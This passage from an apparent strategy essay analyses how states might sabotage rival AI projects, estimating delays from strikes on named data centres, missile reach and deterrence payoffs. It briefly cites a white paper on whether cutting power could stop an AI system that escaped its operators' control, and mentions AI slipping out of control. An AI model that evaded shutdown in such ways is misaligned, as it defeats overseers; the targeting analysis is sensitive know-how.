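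AI projects are vulnerable to such attacks because many of their chips are in a few places. Epoch AI's *Data centers* covers 99 sites, and the five largest, all in the United States, have 28 percent of the combined server power. The largest, Colossus 2, has the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100 chips, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about a million. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the 86 sites it covered in September 2026 held about 44 percent of the world's AI computing power, so the five largest probably hold about an eighth of the world's total. A single company relies on far fewer sites than the whole industry, so losing one or two could deprive it of a large share of its chips.

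### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

The best-documented attacks on data centres took place in the Gulf in March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) run by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and a third drone damaged a site in Bahrain when it struck nearby. Amazon reported structural damage, lost power and, in some places, water damage from fighting the fires (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). The outages affected banking and payments (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*).

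Within days of the drone strikes, Amazon warned that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). In April, disruption at a second group of facilities took all of Amazon's Bahrain region offline. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* adds that cruise missiles later hit the Bahraini data centre, and that Iranian state media said they had "destroyed" it. In September, Amazon announced that it could not restart one site in the UAE and several in Bahrain, where it has three (Arab News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers*, 2026). It said its next update on Bahrain would come in early 2027, so the outage there will probably last at least nine months.

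This shows that fairly cheap weapons can put a data centre out of use for a long time, even with a near miss. It is weaker evidence about how quickly a determined government could rebuild one, because Amazon had little reason to rush expensive new equipment into range of the same drones while the war continued.

Amazon's customers recovered much sooner than its buildings did. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, quotes the company as saying that most had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. A leader in AI could do the same if it had enough chips elsewhere. The delay would then depend on what it had left as well as on how long the ruined site took to rebuild.

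### How long rebuilding takes

The table gives ordinary construction and supply times. Most come from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025). The range for a gigawatt site comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), and the time for fitting out a building from Epoch AI's *Data centers buildout speeds*.

| What the developer has to replace | Usual time |
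|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of chips | About 6 months |
| The interior of a building whose shell survives | About 5 months, or longer if power or cooling is late |
| A data centre for hundreds of thousands of chips | 1–2 years |
| A site with a gigawatt of power | 1–3.6 years |
| A very large power plant | 2–3 years |
| Much of the equipment in a chip factory | About 2 years |
| A leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

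A developer in a hurry can build much faster. The company xAI built its first Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. A bombed site might already have permits, roads and a grid connection, which would save time. But the builders would first have to clear the wreckage, and might have to work under the threat of another attack.

Chip supply could also delay them. Voronoi's *Ranked* gives figures for the five largest suppliers that total about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. Replacing the chips in Colossus 2 would take about a month of those suppliers' output, but none of it is spare. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* describes factories that cannot make enough advanced processors and memory, and a market where even small clusters are hard to rent. Ordering more chips would not help quickly, since Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain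 constraints* allows 16 weeks between the production of logic wafers and the finished chips. A government would have to take chips that other buyers had ordered or that were already running in other data centres.

Money would be a smaller obstacle. Rebuilding Colossus 2 would cost about $55 billion at Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, and a state that believed it was months from a decisive capability would surely pay that.

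Damage to chip factories takes the longest to repair, but attacking them would do the least to delay a breakout already under way. The leader in the worked example has 2 months of work left when the first attack lands, and it already has the chips for that work. Destroying the factories would matter only if the attacker also destroyed most of those chips. The leader might then need years instead of months to replace them.

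### Cutting off the electricity

Cutting a data centre's power, a milder form of attack, might not stop it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, examines whether American authorities could use a power cut to stop an AI system that had escaped its operators' control, and concludes that they could not count on it. In two recent events, data centres that had lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. Most of the other obstacles the paper describes are legal or institutional and would not restrain a foreign attacker, but backup power would work just as well against one.

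Backup generators need fuel, so a long enough power cut would still interrupt the work. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* reports that some of the largest sites, including Stargate and Meta's Hyperion, also have gas turbines. A data centre with its own power plant is less exposed to an attack on distant power lines, but the attacker can hit the plant instead. A large plant may take years to replace, though the leader could shorten the delay by bringing in temporary generators or moving the undamaged chips to another site. Because the chips survive, an attack on power alone will usually cause less delay than one that also destroys the servers.

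### How much of the project the attacker has to destroy

Gan's rule, that the pace of research rises with the square root of computing power, gives a rough idea of how the delay depends on the share of chips destroyed. Let $s$ be that share, $T$ the number of months until the leader has replaced the chips, and $W$ the months of work it had left at full pace. Research continues at a fraction $p = \sqrt{1-s}$ of its former pace, and the delay is

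$$\min\left\{W\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right),\; T(1-p)\right\}$$

The first term applies if the leader finishes on its surviving chips, and the second if the replacements arrive first. If the attack destroys all the chips, the delay is $T$. The table assumes that 2 months of work remain, as in the worked example, and that all the replacements arrive together.

| Share of chips destroyed | Delay if replacement takes 6 months | Delay if it takes 12 months | Delay if it takes 24 months |
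|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 months | 0.8 months | 0.8 months |
| 75% | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| 90% | 4.1 months | 4.3 months | 4.3 months |
| 97% | 5 months | 9.5 months | 9.5 months |
| 100% | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |

Unless the attacker destroys nearly all the chips, the time needed to rebuild hardly matters, because the leader would finish before a replacement data centre opened. A strike that destroyed three-quarters of the leader's chips would be one of the most costly acts of sabotage in history but would gain the slower state only 2 months. To gain the 11 months it needs with a single strike, the slower state would have to destroy almost 98 percent of the chips and prevent the leader from replacing them for about a year.

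The rule is least reliable in the bottom rows. A small remnant might be unable to train the leader's best model, but it might also be more useful than the rule implies. Three percent of Colossus 2, about 44,000 H100-equivalents, could complete a training run of $10^{26}$ operations in a little over two months. According to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, most of this year's Claude models took less computation than that.

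### Building underground

Hendrycks and colleagues consider it impractical for a leader to protect its chips by burying them. They write that an underground data centre can take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, which adds several years, and that total spending would reach several hundred billion dollars. They add that the largest supercomputers would be very hard to cool underground and almost impossible to expand tenfold later. Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction.

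Little outside evidence supports the exact figures. If an ordinary large data centre takes one to two years to build, the multiplier implies three to ten years for a buried one, so the "several additional years" fit the lower part of that range. The cost depends mostly on size. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of server power costs 44 billion dollars, including 30 billion for computing hardware, which would cost much the same anywhere. If burial made everything else five times as expensive, a gigawatt would cost about 100 billion dollars. Several hundred billion is therefore plausible for a site of several gigawatts, but a 5-gigawatt site would cost about 220 billion even above ground.

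In a more recent case, the UAE is revising its plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi after Iranian attacks, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Officials now expect to spread most of the campus across the country and are considering building some of it underground. They might put the facilities with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. They also plan air defences and may use blast-resistant concrete. Reuters could not determine how this would affect the cost or the schedule, and G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned.

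Burying part of a project therefore seems feasible. Companies have already put data centres in old mines, bunkers and caves in the United States, China and Europe. But the Emirati plans also suggest that a government that wants to protect several gigawatts of chips will prefer to disperse most of them, which supports Hendrycks and colleagues' broader point that burying everything is difficult.

A buried data centre would still need equipment on the surface. A site the size of Colossus 2 would have to get rid of more than a gigawatt of heat. An attacker who could not reach the chips could try to destroy the cooling equipment or power supply above them. Burial would still shorten the delay from such an attack, because the leader would keep its chips and could probably resume work after months instead of years. But the leader could not bury its chips within a 6-month breakout, so it would have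 to start digging years before.

### Spreading the work over several sites

Dispersing data centers is quicker than burying them because it uses familiar kinds of buildings. *Data Centers 2026*, by Data Center Richness, describes training across several buildings and campuses as a growing focus for the industry. Google, for example, has groups of campuses around Omaha, Nebraska, and Columbus, Ohio. This gives an attacker more buildings to hit, although each group is still within one metropolitan area.

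Training one model at sites hundreds of kilometres apart is harder because the chips normally have to combine their results after every training step, which can mean every few seconds. Inside a building, they do this over short, very fast links. Between distant sites, it takes a great deal of fibre-optic capacity, and chips may sit idle while they wait for one another. Developers can have the sites share results less often, but the model may then learn less from the same amount of computation. The cables between sites would also become targets.

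These limits matter less for the rest of the research. Thousands of copies of an AI researcher can run separately, and many experiments fit on a small part of one site. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a model are smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could train it. In an intelligence recursion, the leader might lose the ability to train its largest model and still continue much of its research.

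Dispersal would also make it much harder to destroy nearly all of the leader's chips. Suppose the leader divided them equally between ten sites. Destroying nine sites would delay it by about 4 months, and an 11-month delay would require destroying all ten. If each strike had a 95 percent chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that all ten succeeded would be about 60 percent.

### What bombing did to nuclear programmes

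States have bombed nuclear facilities several times, and the results suggest that the damage to a facility can be a poor guide to how long the programme is delayed. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Iraq never rebuilt it, so the attack succeeded completely if judged only by its effect on the reactor.

Its effect on Iraq's search for a bomb is much less clear. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq had no real nuclear weapons programme before the attack and started a secret one in response. The attack also forced Iraq to enrich uranium, which was slower and harder than using the reactor. Even so, Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon a decade later, when the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped it. On this account, the bombing delayed one route to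 a bomb and made Iraq more determined to find another that was harder for foreign governments to see.

The strikes on Iran in June 2025 were much larger. Israel attacked nuclear sites, scientists and military targets for several days. American bombers then struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and American missiles hit a complex at Isfahan. The United States used its heaviest conventional bombs on Fordow, which was deep inside a mountain.

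President Trump declared the sites "obliterated". A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, but the Pentagon soon announced an estimate of one to two years. Rafael Grossi, who heads the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. As with Stuxnet, the estimates differed partly because they measured different things. Rebuilding an industrial enrichment plant would take much longer than setting up a few hundred centrifuges in a secret workshop.

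Later events left the length of the delay uncertain. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, most of the way to weapons grade. At the end of 2025, inspectors still could not verify its location or condition. The strikes had destroyed much of Iran's capacity to enrich, but if Iran could recover the uranium, it would still have the product of years of enrichment. In February 2026, eight months after the strikes, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

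An AI developer could save its most valuable product far more easily. The weights of a finished model fit on a few storage drives, and the developer can keep copies in many places. In the Gulf, Amazon permanently lost only data that customers had stored nowhere else. A strike on a well-prepared leader would therefore destroy chips and buildings but leave its models, code and most of its researchers' knowledge intact. But the leader would have more trouble hiding a replacement facility, because it would need power and cooling for many thousands of chips, while a small group of centrifuges can run in an ordinary industrial building.

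### The plausible range

If a slower state destroyed one of a leader's several large data centres, it would probably delay the leader by less than a month, because the leader could move its most important work to the others. Destroying three-quarters to nine-tenths of the leader's chips might delay it by 2 to 4 months. Destroying nearly all of a concentrated project would delay the leader by about 5 months if it could quickly refill surviving buildings with requisitioned chips, and by one to three years if it had to rebuild the sites. Destroying leading chip factories as well could extend the delay further.

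Delaney counts sabotage as effective if it delays the leader by at least six months. A single physical attack could do this, but only if it reached nearly all the leader's chips. A single cyberattack probably could not cause that much delay. Delaney also considers a nuclear explosion high above the United States, which could damage electronics and power grids across the country and set AI back by years, but would be an attack on the whole country rather than a limited act of sabotage.

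The slower state could also strike again. A cyberattacker needs a new way in after each repair, whereas a missile force can use satellites to see where the leading state is rebuilding. Repeated strikes could extend the delay from months to years if the slower state had enough weapons and was willing to keep fighting.

The estimated delays would be shorter if the leader had spare buildings with power and cooling, stockpiled chips, or more widely dispersed sites. They would also shrink as better algorithms let the surviving chips do more. A chip shortage would lengthen them, since the leader would have fewer replacements to requisition.

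The leader's breakout time matters at least as much. If it were 12 months instead of 6, the leader would have 8 months of work left when the first attack landed, and the slower state would need to delay it by only 5 months. If the leader needed a year to replace its losses, destroying three-quarters of its chips would delay it by 6 months instead of 2, which would be enough.

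## Which states can reach which targets

A threat of sabotage can replace equal breakout times only if the state with the longer breakout time can damage the leader's project. The important question is which targets it could damage by cyberattack, through agents on the spot, or with conventional weapons. Nuclear reach is less of a constraint, since existing intercontinental missiles can strike any part of the United States, according to *Golden Dome Missile Threats* (2025), a chart from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency. But a threat to stop a training run would be much less believable if the state had to use nuclear weapons to carry it out.

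### China against the United States

China has shown considerable reach in cyberspace. In February 2024, American agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, had kept access to some energy, water, transport and communications networks for at least five years, apparently to disrupt them in a crisis. Data centres depend on several of these services. The laboratories also look exposed. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model today. Hackers who can copy a model's weights may also be able to corrupt them.

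China's conventional missiles are a weaker threat. *China's DF-27 Conventional ICBM & ASBM* (Erickson, 2025) draws on the Pentagon's 2025 report on China's forces, which lists the DF-27 as a conventional intercontinental missile already in service. No other country is publicly known to have one. The DF-27's range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres covers Alaska, Hawaii and part of the continental United States, but the largest data centres are farther away. Colossus 2 in Tennessee and Stargate in Texas are more than 9,000 kilometres from the nearest point in China. Google's campuses around Omaha and Columbus are also out of range.

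China also has about 1,000 land-attack cruise missiles, according to the DIA, and is beginning to field some that could reach Alaska, Hawaii and the West Coast. A ship or submarine could carry missiles closer to the inland sites, but it would have to cross the Pacific without the US Navy stopping it. Hypersonic missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre, and Hendrycks and colleagues are probably right that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against them. China has about 600 hypersonic weapons, but the DIA says only that it may have deployed a conventional hypersonic glide vehicle able to reach Alaska.

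This may change. Army Recognition's *Missile threats against the U.S. to quintuple by 2035* reports an American intelligence forecast that adversaries' arsenals will grow from about 3,000 missiles to more than 16,000 by 2035. Many of these would be nuclear, but 2035 may be too late to matter if AI replaces the best human researchers in the next few years. The United States is also planning a national missile defence called Golden Dome, though Lieutenant General Adams told the House Armed Services Committee that China and Russia are probably developing ways to defeat it.

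Even a missile with enough range could be dangerous to use, because the target might mistake a conventional strike for a nuclear one. Delaney notes that China's older long-range missiles, the DF-5B and DF-41, seem to give it no way to launch a strike that Washington would know was non-nuclear. The DF-27 gives China a conventional option, but American officers still could not be sure what an approaching missile carried.

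### How many targets matter

In a later essay, Michael Mazarr describes an argument he made with two RAND colleagues that the threat behind MAIM is not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney reports the opposite view, that computing power is currently very centralised and fairly easy to sabotage or destroy. If so, an attacker might need to hit only a few very large sites.

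Which view is right depends on what the leader can do with its remaining chips. Destroying the five largest American sites would remove about an eighth of the world's AI computing power. If that were a quarter of what the United States could pool for a national project, then by Gan's square-root rule research would continue at 87 percent of its former pace, and the last two months of work would take only nine days longer. Mazarr's figure of hundreds of targets is therefore closer to correct for a government that could requisition chips from every company.

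A single company acting alone would be much easier to stop, since it might do most of its training at one or two sites. Training may also be concentrated at a few sites early in a government's breakout, before the government has taken control of other companies' chips. A slower state that could reach only a handful of sites would therefore have a better threat against a reckless company than against a determined government.

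### The United States against China

If China took the lead, the United States would have better conventional means of attack. In June 2025, it sent stealth bombers from Missouri to Iran and back. Its Tomahawk cruise missiles have a range of about 1,600 kilometres, and Huawei's campus at Horinger is about 500 kilometres from the sea. A submarine in the Yellow Sea could reach the campus, although Chinese air defences might shoot down some of the missiles. The United States has only about twenty stealth bombers, so it could more plausibly destroy a few large sites than hundreds of smaller ones.

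In 2014, the New York Times and Der Spiegel reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency had also broken into servers at the headquarters of Huawei, which now designs many of China's AI chips. That access is weak evidence of what the agency could disrupt today, because it dates from more than a decade ago and China has had good reason to improve its security since.

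The United States would probably have to hit more sites than China would for the same effect. The gap in computing power between Colossus 2 and Horinger is wider than the gap between the two countries, so Horinger holds a smaller share of China's computing power than Colossus 2 does of America's. Few other Chinese sites seem to be larger than Horinger. But China's total is much smaller, so the United States would have to destroy far fewer chips.

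The United States has less need of sabotage than China while it leads the race, but it has the stronger conventional reach. China has the longer breakout time and can probably see more of its rival's work, but it would have to rely mostly on cyberattacks and local agents against the largest American sites. A cyberattack would probably delay the United States by weeks, and China might need a delay of months.

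### Russia

Russia has little hope of building superintelligence first, but it has some of the best means of stopping others. According to the DIA chart, it has 300 to 600 land-attack cruise missiles and can already strike large parts of the United States with them from aircraft, ships, submarines and ground launchers. Russia could also threaten a Chinese project, since Horinger is just over 1,000 kilometres from Russian territory.

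Russia also has experience with the relevant kinds of cyberattack. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, who had it back within hours. In 2020, investigators found that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds and used it to enter American government agencies and technology companies. Russia could attempt the same kind of attack through software that AI developers use.

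Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack AI projects because it cannot otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja suspect, for similar reasons, that Russia might prefer preventive war. China can hope to follow the leader closely, and it would gain more than Russia from stealing a model because it would have chips to run it on.

But sabotage would not give Russia time to catch up. Suppose its breakout time is 60 months and the other figures match the worked example, in which the leader needs 6 months. Without sabotage, Russia would finish 56 months behind. To reduce that gap to a tolerable 3 months, it would have to delay the leader by 53 months, which would take fourteen successful attacks if each caused a 4-month delay. Russia could not realistically keep this up, so it would have to persuade the leader to stop for good, probably by threatening wider punishment.

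This matters even if the United States and China reach an agreement that satisfies both. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect sabotage if any rival considers its project an unacceptable risk. A joint US–Chinese project might reassure both countries but alarm Russia, so Russia could have something close to a veto. More potential saboteurs also mean more false alarms. In the earlier example, a second state watching independently would raise the chance of at least one false alarm in three years from about 72 percent to about 92 percent.

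China could benefit from Russian attacks on an American breakout, but it could not rely on them. Each country might hold back in the hope that the other would take the risk. Russia might also attack the Chinese programme next.

### States with little reach

Most countries have neither a fast AI programme nor the means to sabotage one far away. If the United States broke out, Brazil or Indonesia could not overtake it or stop it. A sabotage regime gives such countries no security of their own, because they can only hope that a stronger state will act.

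A state that cannot sabotage the leading project itself might rely on an ally to do it, but their interests would have to match. Many countries with advanced economies depend on the United States for their defence, and they could hardly expect it to sabotage its own project. They might welcome Chinese sabotage if they feared a loss of control over AI, but probably not if their main fear was Chinese dominance. A country allied with the slower state would be in a better position if that state wanted to stop the leader rather than replace it.

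A treaty body could act for states that have no suitable ally. With the joint off-switch that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, a small country could have a say in stopping the leader without owning long-range missiles. But a leader planning a breakout could disconnect its chips from the switch first. This would give other states a clear warning, though the treaty body would have to rely on its stronger members or its own forces to act on it.

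A few smaller states could slow the leader without attacking anyone, because the leader depends on their industry. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory. If their governments stopped exports, this could slow the growth of the leader's computing power over several years, but it would do little to interrupt a 6-month breakout on chips the leader already had.

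### How location changes reach

A country that cannot reach the leader's homeland may be able to reach its data centres abroad. Iran has no missile that can hit Tennessee, but Amazon's buildings in the Gulf were within range of cheap drones. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a reprinted CNN report, reports that Iran and the United States have attacked at least five data centres in the region, including an Iranian one. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also published a list of 29 technology targets, including sites owned by Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

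The planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi would put far more of the leader's computing power within Iran's reach. OpenAI agreed to take 1 of its 5 gigawatts, nearly as much power as Colossus 2 uses. OpenAI had not signed a lease by September, according to *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. Soliman argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* (2026) that it would be misguided to treat the strikes as the end of the region's ambitions.

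If the campus in Abu Dhabi is built, it will also be easier for China to hit than the sites in Tennessee and Texas. Abu Dhabi is about 2,500 kilometres from western China, and the DF-26 missile, which China has in large numbers, has a range of about 4,000 kilometres. The missiles would have to cross other countries, and the attack would harm the Emirates as well as the United States. But China might consider an attack on the campus less likely to start a nuclear war than an attack on American soil.

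In principle, a leader could reassure its rivals by putting its most powerful data centres somewhere like Alaska, far from large cities but within range of the DF-27. It could also concentrate its chips in fewer places. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM suggests that states which value mutual vulnerability might agree to centralise their computing power even if technology no longer required it. But a leader would give up a real advantage. It could also begin to move the chips before breaking out, so an agreement would have to treat such a move as a warning sign.

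Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and lies less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese coast, within range of weapons that could not reach the United States. China could cut off the supply by blockading the island or destroying its chip factories. Like an export ban, this would come too late to stop a short breakout, but the threat might discourage the leader from planning a long one. Delaney adds that attacks on AI sites in the United States would seem less outlandish if fighting had already begun over Taiwan.

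Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more high-end chips at home so that it depends less on Taiwan. This is sensible economic policy, but it is in tension with their advice on deterrence, because China's shorter-range missiles can't reach factories that move from Taiwan to Arizona.

### Combinations of breakout time and reach

The table considers an agreement from the position of one state facing a leader with a short breakout time.

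| The state's breakout time | Its reach | Example | Is the arrangement stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Strong | China, if it caught up | Fairly, since it can restart or attack, but it has little warning |
| Short | Weak | A close AI rival with little military power | Only while it can tolerate the lag after a late restart |
| Long | Strong | Russia | Possibly, if warning comes early and its reach lasts |
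| Long | Weak | Most countries | No, unless an ally or treaty body acts for it |

Sabotage threats can replace equal breakout times only in the third case. In the first two, the state gets much of its protection from its own AI programme. In the fourth, the agreement may survive because the state is too weak to disrupt it, but the state has no reason to trust the agreement.

China falls between the last two cases. It can probably get into many American networks, but cyberattacks alone would probably not delay a leader long enough if the leader's breakout time were 6 months. If it were a year, China would be much closer to the third case.

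### Why reach may follow the AI lead

A state's reach can change during a breakout. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first country to build superintelligence could use it to improve its cyber offence and defence. The increasingly capable models it built along the way would provide some of that improvement earlier. The slower state might therefore become less able to sabotage the leader just when it needed to.

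In the worked example, the slower state needs three successful attacks, each before its own deadline. If it gets one attempt per attack, with an 80 percent chance of success each time, its chance of succeeding at all three is about 51 percent. If the leader's improving defences reduce the chances to 80, 50 and 20 percent, the combined chance is 8 percent. The chances for successive attacks could fall steeply because, as in Gan's model, a constant lag in time can become a much larger gap in capability.

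The leader might also replace the workers whom foreign spies could recruit. A commenter on Delaney's review imagines a laboratory where AI agents write and check all the code, so it needs few human workers. China might then conclude that sabotage was hopeless and try to speed up its own programme instead.

AI could affect physical reach too. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) examine how it might change the contests between hiding and finding and between cyber offence and defence. A leader with better AI might hide its sites better or detect an approaching submarine sooner. In the longer run, it might build much better missile defences. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient in any case. That would reduce its rivals' reach even without a large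 US lead.

This effect has limits. An attacker with weaker AI than the defender's needs to find only one weakness that the defender missed, and stolen or openly released models might keep it close enough to do so. Missiles and submarines also lose their value more slowly than hidden access to a network, because the leader must build new defences against them rather than just fix its software. A state with plenty of conventional reach, such as Russia, could therefore keep its threat longer than one that depended on hackers. China's land-based conventional missiles cannot yet reach the largest American sites, so it would have the most to lose from a rapid improvement in American cyber defence.

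## Whether the threatened loss outweighs the prize

Even if a slower state can reach the leader's data centres, the leader may decide that a breakout is worth the risk of sabotage. As an illustration, let complying with the agreement be worth 0 to the leader and a successful breakout be worth $G$. A breakout that ends in sabotage costs the leader $C$, and sabotage succeeds with probability $q$. On average, a breakout is then worth

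$$(1-q)G - qC$$

The threat deters the leader if this is below zero, which means that

$$q > \frac{G}{G+C}$$

The table sets the prize, $G$, at 100.

| Cost of sabotage to the leader ($C$) | Chance of success needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 0 | No chance is enough |
| 10 | More than 91% |
| 50 | More than 67% |
| 100 | More than 50% |
| 300 | More than 25% |

The slower state would struggle to reach the higher figures. In the earlier examples, its monitoring caught 80 percent of breakouts, the leader had a one-in-four chance of finishing before the slower state could attack, and there was a 51 percent chance that all three attacks would succeed. If these chances are independent, $q$ is about 31 percent, even if the government is certain to order the attacks. The leader's loss from sabotage would then have to be about 2.3 times its gain from a successful breakout.

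Deterrence depends on the leader's own estimate of $q$, which may be even lower. Mazarr points out that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could block the attack. A leader confident of getting there first would therefore give the threat little weight.

### If sabotage costs only the project

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that even a credible threat of sabotage would deter a state from pursuing superintelligence. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a state which halted its own AI development would suffer essentially the same "loss of the program" as the victim of an attack. This puts $C$ in the formula close to zero. If $C$ is 1 and $G$ is 100, the leader will break out unless it thinks sabotage is at least 99 percent likely to succeed. If $C$ is zero, a failed attempt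 leaves the leader no worse off than holding back.

The argument works best if complying means giving up AI development altogether. But under MAIM, a leader that stops short of an intelligence recursion can keep its data centres, its customers and most of its research, and it could lose some of these in an attack. Rebuilding Colossus 2, for example, would cost about $55 billion, and the owner would lose income in the meantime. Milder sabotage, such as a cyberattack that spoiled a few weeks of training, would cost much less and bring $C$ closer to zero.

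Even the larger loss may be small compared with the prize. If a government valued a decisive strategic advantage at $5 trillion, the threat of losing $55 billion would deter it only if the attack were about 99 percent certain to succeed. Rehman and colleagues are wrong that the two losses must be the same, but the difference may be too small to matter.

### Why denial slides towards punishment

The formula assumes that successful sabotage ends the breakout. Abecassis expects it only to cause delay, which he thinks is too little to deter a state that hopes for world dominance or fears for its survival. Let $f$ be the chance that the leader still wins after a successful attack. The threat then deters it only if

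$$q > \frac{G}{(1-f)G + C}$$

Suppose $G$ is 100, $C$ is 10 and $f$ is one half. The right-hand side is about 1.7, and since no probability can exceed 1, the threat would not deter the leader even if sabotage were certain. In the worked example, $f$ would be close to 1 after a single attack, because the leader would still finish 10 months ahead.

The slower state could try to make its sabotage more decisive, which would lower $f$. If it could not, it would have to raise $C$ by threatening things the leader valued more than the project. With $f$ at one half and an 80 percent chance that the sabotage succeeded, $C$ would have to exceed 75. If the leader lost only 10 from the sabotage itself, other attacks, such as those on military bases or ports, would have to add more than 65.

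Abecassis concludes that MAIM would probably have to threaten assets unrelated to AI, or even general hostilities, to be potent enough. That would turn a threat of denial into a threat of punishment, which he considers far more dangerous because strategists often regard denial as more stable and less escalatory. A bigger threat may also be less believable, so raising $C$ could lower the leader's estimate of $q$.

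Abecassis sees governments' frequent dislike of risk as the one thing in MAIM's favour. A high chance of losing a huge investment, or of starting a war, might deter a cautious leader even if the average result of a breakout looked good. If the leader gave losses twice the weight of gains, the chance of success needed in the original formula would fall from 50 to 33 percent when $C$ is 100. When $C$ is 10, the threat is already weak and caution would help less, lowering the chance needed only from 91 to 83 percent.

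Fear or ambition could also make a government accept risks that it would normally refuse. Abecassis adds that private companies do most AI development, so a government might let them continue because it feared it would lose the race if it stepped in. It might then end up in a breakout without weighing the prize against the threat.

### Slowing a leader that will not stop

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats of sabotage can be useful even against a state determined to build superintelligence, because protecting its project would slow its research and the escalation ladder would push it towards safer methods. They also doubt that any state would press on regardless of the consequences if it expected such a response.

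Defending against sabotage might not slow a breakout much. If the leader in the worked example used a fifth of its chips to defend its networks, its research would continue at 89 percent of its former pace under Gan's square-root rule. A 6-month breakout would take about three weeks longer, and sabotage would be less likely to succeed. Dispersing or burying data centres would cost more, but the leader could do that years before it broke out.

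Changing the leader's method could achieve more. Suppose that $G$ is 100 and $C$ is 50, and that sabotage has a 90 percent chance of stopping a recursion but only a 30 percent chance of stopping a slower project led by human researchers. On average, the recursion is worth −35 to the leader and the slower project is worth 55. The leader still breaks out, but by the slower method. If that took 12 months instead of 6, the rival would have to delay it by 5 months instead of 11. People would also have more chance to notice an AI system slipping out of control. This works only if the leader believes that its rival could tell the two methods apart.

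*Against racing to AGI* argues that a race speeds up both sides, whereas mutual deterrence slows both down. A slowdown is welcome to anyone who mainly fears a loss of control, but it does less for a slower state that fears domination. If sabotage cut both countries' pace by a third, breakout times of 6 and 18 months would become 9 and 27. With a 2-month detection time, the slower state would then finish 20 months behind the leader instead of 14. Sabotage narrows the gap only if it slows the leader more than the slower state.

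### How large the prize is

The prize would be smaller if AI could not yield a decisive strategic advantage. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome countermeasures, and others who expect spies to steal any advantage soon. If the leader shared these doubts and put $G$ at 20 instead of 100, a threat with a $C$ of 10 would need a 67 percent chance of success instead of 91 percent. But a slower state that shared them would also have less reason to attack.

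The risk of losing control also reduces the value of the prize. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes, based on surveys of AI researchers, that racing to superintelligence carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. At that risk, if the leader values a superintelligence under its control at 100 and losing control at −500, a completed breakout is worth only 10 on average, and a threat with a $C$ of 10 needs just over a 50 percent chance of success. If the leader valued losing control at less than about −567, it would not want to break out even without a threat.

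### When restraint pays without sabotage

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), examines when two countries would voluntarily hold back. In its model, each country chooses either an ordinary pace of development or an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one country reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The winner receives $A$ and the other country receives $B$. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to $x$, which is less than one half. Any acceleration lowers both countries' payoffs by $c$, which represents shared dangers such as a loss of control.

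The result depends on whether

$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c$$

The left-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival does not, before counting the danger. If this gain exceeds $c$, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If $c$ is larger, they are in a coordination game, in which each wants to hold back as long as it expects the other to hold back too.

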